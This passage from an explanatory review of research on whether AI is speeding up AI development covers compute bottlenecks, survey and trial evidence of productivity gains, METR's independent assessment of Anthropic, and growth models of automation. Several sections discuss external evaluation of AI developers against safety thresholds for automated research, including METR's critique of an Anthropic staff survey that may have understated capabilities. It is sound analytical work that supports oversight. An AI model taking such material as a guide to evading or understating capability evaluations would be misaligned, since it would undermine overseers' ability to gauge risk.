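| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas must get easier to find |

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, progress accelerates if the elasticity is above one. If the elasticity is exactly one, progress accelerates only if labour's weight exceeds five sixths. Below one, fixed compute caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier, in which case a fixed human staff could have produced an explosion too. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

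The estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should buy much more compute per researcher when it becomes cheap relative to wages. These companies did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above one.

Whitfill and Wu then redefined the compute input. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so researchers might need experiments close to the size of the leading models. If compute becomes half as expensive but the leading models need ten times as much of it, each such experiment costs five times as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers over the decade, yet they took up a growing share of companies' spending, as happens when companies cannot do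 without an input. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether a researcher needs a certain amount of compute or a certain number of large experiments. Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, and they acknowledge that it could make their estimate of −0.10 badly wrong. The ratio is in doubt even for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that experiments took 90 percent of the company's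 research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10 percent.

The 2.58 estimate is fragile as well. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. The 0.89 estimate is below one, which means fixed compute stops an explosion, though they describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar.

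Forethought answers the objection by noting that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This holds for experiments of a fixed difficulty. But better algorithms also make the leading models more powerful, and if experiments must grow along with those models, the chips can run no more of them than before. Forethought's answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. AI researchers might get steadily better at this, which Whitfill and Wu's model leaves out.

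Past data are unlikely to show how strong the feedback is, because staff, chips and model sizes all grew together. Ho and Whitfill called for experiments instead, and Whitfill and Wu plan to run some. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or vary the amount of AI labour, which would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, compute is a bottleneck. The managers' answers would be guesses, but better informed than those of outsiders.

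### Gains that depend on scale

A shortage of compute also matters if better algorithms help mainly in large training runs, and there is now evidence on this. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results to estimate how much less compute a language model needed to reach a given performance. Their estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold. With published estimates for other innovations added, the total was still under a hundredfold.

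Much of the missing gain appeared when they compared models of different sizes. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time. Transformers, which process many pieces at once, then replaced them. In these experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which also helps more at large scale, multiplies the gain by 3.7. Everything else in their reconstruction multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold.

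The 3,360 figure is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. It also conflicts with the results of Ho and colleagues, who found little sign in their data that new algorithms had changed how performance improves with scale. But historically, newer algorithms and larger training budgets arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues varied them independently, which makes their evidence that the gains depend on scale stronger than their estimate of the total.

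The returns to research look lower on these figures. A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year. If research effort tripled every year, the returns would be about 0.7, or below 0.1 if we count only the gains available at every scale. These numbers are probably too low, because the tripling describes recent years and effort may have grown more slowly before. But they show that much of the usual estimate depends on training runs getting bigger.

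The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. If developers invented nothing new and trained the same modern transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency would appear to rise by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as training runs grow. It would not improve at all relative to the previous year's transformer. An AI system working with a fixed amount of training compute would get none of that 63 percent gain.

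Scale dependence does not rule out a software-only acceleration. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a new algorithm could then raise capability more for a developer with a large training budget, even if that budget never grows. Leading companies already have very large budgets, and they could also look for methods that suit smaller training runs. Finding another algorithm as important as the transformer may be the harder problem. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm that is much better at large scale can look ordinary in a small test, so researchers short of compute could miss the most important discoveries.

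### When the easy improvements run out

The historical estimates also assume that AI systems doing research could find the same range of improvements as people. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty drop this assumption in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026). Their model treats improvements as apples on a tree, which an AI system can reach only up to a certain height. Because AI labour is plentiful, the system quickly picks all the apples within reach, and further spending on it then brings almost nothing. A more capable system can reach apples higher up.

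In one test that fits this picture, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found speedups cheaply at first, but nearly stopped making progress after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The result for the agents comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general.

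If the model is right, the returns to research for a given AI system start high and then collapse, so an average from human history describes neither phase. Acceleration would depend on whether the discoveries a system can make are enough to build one that can make harder discoveries, and adding more copies of the same system would not help.

### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combine these estimates into a test of whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. One point is roughly the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The condition is:

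returns to research × extra research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

They set the returns to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both appear to triple each year. The 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, and it means that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index, so a doubling adds 4.5. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, the remaining term must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each point of capability must add at least about 15 percent to research effort.

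If each point adds about 15 percent to research effort, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency roughly double that effort. With returns of 1, that is just enough to double efficiency again in the same time.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56.

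The 6.5 is the best-measured input, but it assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equivalent increase in compute. Scale dependence puts that assumption in doubt. Growth in research effort is partly a guess, because companies do not publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. The effort added per point is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The table changes one assumption at a time.

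| Assumption | Threshold per point | Actual gain per point | Strength of loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year | 23% | 9% | 0.38 |
| Research effort doubles each year instead of tripling | 10% | 9% | 0.89 |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Staff are four times as productive, but labour is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
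| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% | 1.13 |

Two of these changes raise the strength of the feedback above one. The tenfold growth is Anson Ho's 2026 estimate for all of AI development, including work on a model after its main training run. If that estimate and the fourfold gain are both right, AI progress already meets the condition. The last row matters because 9 percent is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to have a growing effect, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest models could therefore be above the threshold while the average is still below it.

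Comparing a better model with extra copies of the existing one gives a lower estimate of the missing term. Older data from Epoch AI imply that one more point of capability is worth 15 to 30 percent more copies. Research effort then rises by that percentage multiplied by AI labour's share of research spending. To reach the threshold, that share would have to be about half if a point is worth 30 percent more copies, and over 100 percent, which is impossible, if it is worth 15 percent. Even a 9 percent rise in research effort per point would require a share between 29 and 58 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the true share is still low, which is another reason to doubt the fourfold figure. But it is rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

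## Measurements of how much AI now speeds up AI research

In the test that Cunningham and colleagues propose, the least certain number is how much each gain in AI capability adds to research effort. Evidence comes from randomised trials, surveys, company records and the rate at which new models improve. The trials have the strongest design, but they studied programmers outside the AI companies, using tools that are now old. The evidence from inside the companies is recent and covers AI research itself, but lacks a comparison group working without AI.

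### Randomised trials

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they already worked on. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI mostly where they expected it to help, and the two sets of tasks would not have been comparable. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

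METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

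An 18 percent reduction in time means working about 1.2 times as fast, but METR considers the second trial unreliable and thinks it probably understates how much AI helped. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason, probably the ones where AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR believes AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much more.

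This problem gets worse as AI improves, because fewer developers will agree to work without it. METR has considered having each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. A trial on open-source software would also reveal little about work that AI researchers do and most programmers don't, such as choosing which experiments to run with limited compute.

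### What people report

Surveys are cheaper and can include people who would refuse to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, how much they gained from AI. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

The two answers differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of two days. That is a large gain in speed, but without AI the researcher might not have thought the display worth building. Value is the better guide to research progress, though harder to judge. The sample is also a problem. Angels Den, a site for start-up investors, points out that only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and that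 they may have been unusually keen on AI.

The fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' test comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The company reported it in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The figure is a geometric mean, so answers of two and eight would average to four.

There are several reasons to think fourfold is too high. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, although they had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff. Respondents may also have been thinking of the tasks where AI helps most. According to the system card, the gains were mainly in engineering and less in research judgement, and the pace of Anthropic's overall progress had still not come close to doubling. Staff could be much more productive without doubling that pace, since progress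 also depends on compute.

In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, which the company had used in February to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey was little evidence either way, because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and questionable framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". These flaws could have led the company to understate what AI could do.

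Outside estimates from the first half of 2026 are lower than the figure from Anthropic's survey. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and 1.6 times as fast when the essay was written, just before Anthropic announced Mythos. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, weighed the fourfold survey result against METR's trials and estimated that AI about doubled coding speed. These are informed guesses, and later models have probably increased the speedup.

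### Records inside the companies

Company records don't depend on anyone's memory of how long work used to take. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic itself gives the starting point as under 1 percent in February.

Anthropic's models produced the ratings behind this estimate, so they may share blind spots with the systems whose work they rated. The 26 percent share also can't be converted directly into a speedup. Suppose every piece of work is equally valuable. If the 26 percent is extra work that nobody would otherwise have done, total output is about 35 percent higher. If AI merely replaced people who then had nothing useful to do, output has not risen. If AI also helps with the other 74 percent, the gain could be much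 larger than 35 percent.

AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. In its October 2026 filing to go public, the company put the September share above 90 percent. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. According to the filing, the amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

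Research has sped up by far less than 45 times, partly because coding is only part of the job. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI does not help with the other half, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is one. Eight times as much code then produces √8, or 2.8, times as much research, and 45 times as much code produces 6.7 times as much.

Even these figures assume that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. AI often writes longer code than a person would, and people ask it for tools and tests that they would not have bothered to write themselves. If three quarters of the code now being written adds nothing, an eightfold increase in code is only a twofold increase in useful code, and research output grows by a factor of only 1.4.

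OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used for AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months, so the share must have been at most 1 percent at the start. The increase shows that OpenAI now finds AI labour worth a significant amount of compute that it could have used for experiments, but the figure does not measure how much research the company got in return.

### How fast the models are improving

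If AI is speeding up AI research, new models should improve faster than before. METR's best-known measure of model improvement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6months, compared with about seven months in METR's first estimate, in March 2025. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

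Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

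Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's leading models have horizons well beyond 30 minutes, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks cannot explain why their horizons are growing so quickly. But doubling the horizon does not mean research is twice as fast, and the tasks are mostly software problems with easily checked answers.

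METR staff also studied Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

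The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Its models may also be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case the comparison with rivals would understate the acceleration.

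METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redactions include the reasons for the 80 percent estimate, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

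Anthropic's own estimates have been close to METR's. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling that is plausibly due to AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed that threshold.

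### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

In this calculation, capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Training compute has not started growing faster, so algorithmic efficiency must account for the whole increase by growing 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in labour must be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates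 a labour speedup of roughly tenfold and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models.

The similarity between ten and twelve only weakly supports either number. Surveys of this kind have been unreliable, and the tenfold estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour's weight in research is two thirds instead of a half, the 4-to-9-fold speedup becomes 2.8-to-5.2-fold. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling. If some other change caused most of it, researchers may not have become much faster.

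### The record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's data show a sharper break in trend. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown instead, since each further reduction in loss should take far more compute than the last.

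The sevenfold figure partly reflects how slow progress was before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but mostly through later stages of training.

gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Together with compute that the company had not yet been able to use well, this backlog could explain the sudden fall in loss without any help from AI. It is a strong rival explanation because it accounts for both the slow years and the timing of the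 break. It also implies that the fall should slow down once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a growing contribution from AI could keep it going.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. Two broader capability indexes do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. On December 5, METR hypothesized that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work on a problem (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Until someone tests this hypothesis, the sevenfold figure is a poor guide to how much faster AI is becoming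 useful.

### Why faster progress does not identify its cause

Anthropic's acceleration has a rival explanation too. In 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through problems step by step through large-scale reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index then began rising about twice as fast, when coding agents were too weak to be the reason. Anthropic's scores sped up only once, by a similar amount, in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have adopted the same method later.

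METR accepts part of this, since it thinks factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The dispute is over why progress has stayed fast since then. Adopting a better training method could make the trend line steeper but still straight, while a strengthening feedback loop would make it keep getting steeper. A year of scores from a few models is hardly enough to distinguish the two. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's data and finds that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well.

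Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of Anthropic's newer internal models rule out a single jump in progress followed by a return to the old pace, which the public models alone could suggest. The scores are some evidence that the pace itself has increased, but they don't show how much of the increase comes from AI.

The choice of benchmark also matters. Epoch AI checked four measures of capability for an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, and found no acceleration in one of them. That measure was based on a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Some of the apparent general acceleration may therefore be faster progress on the kinds of task that companies train for.

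In all these records, as in the historical data, several inputs changed together. New training methods and AI labour often arrived in the same few months as more staff and chips, so any of these could have sped up progress, or two of them could have worked better in combination.

### What an experiment could add

One version of the randomised experiments that Cunningham and colleagues propose would separate these causes. A company would give a new internal model to randomly chosen research teams first. The other teams would keep using the previous model for a few weeks, which they would probably accept more readily than working without AI. The company could then compare how much each group reduced the compute needed to train a test model to a fixed standard.

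Varying compute at random as well could show whether it limits what AI labour can achieve. The table gives invented results, in monthly percentage gains in efficiency.

| | Usual compute | Twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 10 | 12 |
| New model | 12 | 20 |

Here the new model speeds up progress by a fifth when compute stays the same, but by two thirds when compute doubles. That pattern would mean compute is a bottleneck and better AI alone would bring much smaller gains. If the new model raised progress by two thirds in both columns, a software-only acceleration would look far more likely.

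However, teams share their discoveries, so those with the old model would benefit from what the others found, and the measured difference would be too small. A few weeks is too short for the rare discoveries that matter most, and a shorter delay for one group would not capture everything a company learns over time about using a new model. Even so, such an experiment would measure the quantity that the 15 percent threshold depends on. If the new model scored four points higher on the Epoch index, it would have to raise research effort by about 75 percent to reach that threshold.

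## Macroeconomic models of growth with cheap machine intelligence

AI research could become much faster without the economy growing much faster, because AI research is a tiny part of the economy. Macroeconomic models estimate how much total output would rise if machines could do more kinds of work at lower cost. Depending on the model, US growth stays close to its usual 2 percent a year or rises above 30 percent.

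### The task model

Most of these models treat production as a set of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or wiring a house. Automation moves a task from people to machines. Aghion and colleagues start from a version that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (which includes machines), L is labour and A is the general level of technology. The exponent α (alpha) reflects how much of the work machines do and equals capital's share of income. In the long run, the growth rate of output per worker equals the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output per worker grows by 1.5 percent when machines do a third of the work and by 3 percent when they do two thirds. Automation raises growth because higher output pays for more machines, which can now do more of the work.

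The historical record contradicts this version. If it were right, two centuries of automation should have kept raising both the growth rate and capital's share of income, but both were roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

Aghion and colleagues resolve the conflict by lowering the elasticity of substitution between tasks from one, its value in Zeira's formula, to less than one. The model then produces Baumol's cost disease. In 1967, William Baumol observed that sectors with rapid productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving ones expand. If farms become ten times as productive, people don't eat ten times as much. They spend more of their income on things like health care and education, so further progress in farming adds less and less to growth.

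### Weak links

Charles Jones calls the slowly improving tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones expects AI to keep improving very rapidly but to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

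Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate the most that output could rise if machines did some tasks at no cost and in unlimited amounts. If those tasks make up a share s of all costs, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is one, so eliminating half of all costs at most doubles output, and eliminating nine tenths raises it at most tenfold. The table shows the largest possible output as a multiple of the original.

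| Free tasks as a share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.5, and freed workers and capital move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so by this formula even infinite software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3. At that value, free and unlimited machine labour for half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of GDP, would raise output by less than 20 percent.

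These figures are so low partly because the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if people did nothing after machines took over their work. The last column of the table shows the limit if workers and capital move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there. This squares the limit, which is why Tadepalli's limit for research with half the tasks automated was four rather than two. If half of all workers moved into the remaining human jobs, with no extra capital, the gain of less than 20 percent would become about 48 percent. The limit is still finite, but it depends on how well people can change occupations.

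Jones and Tonetti studied US industries since 1950 to see how much automation contributed to growth. They found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If no more tasks had passed to machines after 1950, private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023, because those tasks would have stayed with people, who improved more slowly. The evidence is fragile because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines took over each year, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the machines' lead in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

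Their simulations of the future add a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas, and ideas produce more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent in 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Both simulations set the elasticity at 0.3, so whether growth is slow depends as much on how fast machines improve as on weak links.

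### Machines that reproduce themselves

The opposing case starts from an economy in which machines can do every task, including making more machines, so output no longer depends on the number of people. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models of such an economy and find that growth would be far faster in almost all of them, while the labour share would fall towards zero. Automating production is enough to cause these changes. Automating research would speed them up but might not cause them unless production were also automated, so even an intelligence explosion in software might leave the wider economy growing at an ordinary pace.

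In the simplest model of full automation, the growth rate equals the share of output that people invest, multiplied by a machine's yearly output relative to its cost, minus the share of machines that wear out each year. Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20 percent of output and that 5 percent of machines wear out each year. With those figures, the economy grows by 15 percent a year if a machine produces its own cost in a year, and by 30 percent if it produces 1.75 times its cost. If it produces 0.4 times its cost, the ratio of output to capital with which Jones and Tonetti begin, growth is 3 percent. Full automation therefore leads to rapid growth only if the machines are cheap relative to what they produce. If they also keep improving, the growth rate keeps rising.

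Natural resources could slow this process, since machines can't make land. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where a fixed 5 percent of income goes to land and nearly all the rest eventually goes to machines. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when a third of income goes to capital. A resource that machines could not replace at all would eventually stop growth, but Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit is near. Less than 5 percent of income now goes to natural resources, and human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth.

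In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) collected the arguments for and against the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, when far fewer economists took it seriously. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output rises at least 30 percent above its previous peak. One of their arguments relies on the feedback loop between output and research. They calculate that this loop could make growth accelerate even if returns to research were as low as 0.32, the estimate for the whole US economy.

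Another argument rests on the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of the human brain's processing power and the price of chips to calculate that hardware matching one worker would cost about $15,000. If each such system were as productive as the average American worker, investing a fifth of output would be enough for explosive growth. They assume software as efficient as the brain and leave out the cost of robot bodies, so the estimate applies much better to office work than to building houses. They also argue that automating a large part of the economy within a few years could cause a temporary surge in growth.

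Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections. Regulation could prevent explosive growth, but it would probably need lasting cooperation between countries that each had strong reasons to stop cooperating. Some people might prefer human-made goods and services, though Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this preference would be strong enough across the economy to prevent explosive growth. They also complain that critics who mention bottlenecks rarely calculate how much growth those bottlenecks would allow. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even.

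Jones and Tonetti have since supplied the calculation for bottlenecks that this debate lacked. On the other side, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that Epoch AI's GATE model, which combines AI development with the wider economy, produces surges in growth more easily than expected. The AI under debate is also less hypothetical, since it now does much of the programming at the companies that develop it. But self-reproducing machines would also have to mine, build and repair, and Trammell and Korinek say robotics is progressing more slowly.

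### Where the two sides part

The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every essential task. In Trammell and Korinek's, growth stays limited if machines cannot replace people closely enough. The two sides disagree about whether and when machines will be able to do the last essential tasks.

Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will probably still do some tasks for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Trammell and Korinek point out that weak links also create an incentive to remove them, because as wages for the remaining human tasks rise, machines that were once too expensive become worth building. If machines could do all work at some price, however high, they would therefore probably do it eventually,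 but we can't tell from this argument when that would happen.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, disputes how much weak links would hold back growth and expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. Jones's fastest scenario, in the version Bayesian Investor discusses, reaches 13 percent growth by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent.

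Past data cannot settle how well machines will substitute for people. They have so far been poor substitutes in the economy as a whole, but that reflects which tasks machines could do at the time. The overall elasticity of substitution between capital and labour changes when machines become able to do new tasks, even if the elasticity between tasks stays the same.

Even with a permanent weak link, output could grow severalfold. If people always had to do 5 percent of tasks and machines did the rest at no cost, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 3.6-fold rise in output at an elasticity of 0.3 and a twentyfold rise at 0.5. Spread over 30 years, that would add 4.4 or 10.5 percentage points to annual growth. People living through those decades would notice little difference between an economy approaching such a limit and one without a limit.

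### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, whose work supports the two opposing cases, have since built a model together. They and their colleagues published it in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company that sells AI. The model covers the United States up to the start of 2030 and has three scenarios, to which they attach no probabilities.

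The model divides workers by whether AI affects their jobs directly. Those directly affected are the 62 percent in cognitive occupations, such as managers, professionals and office staff. The rest, such as builders, cooks and drivers, do mainly physical work. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, some displaced workers have to look for mainly physical jobs, and the search can be long. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

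| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work is done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
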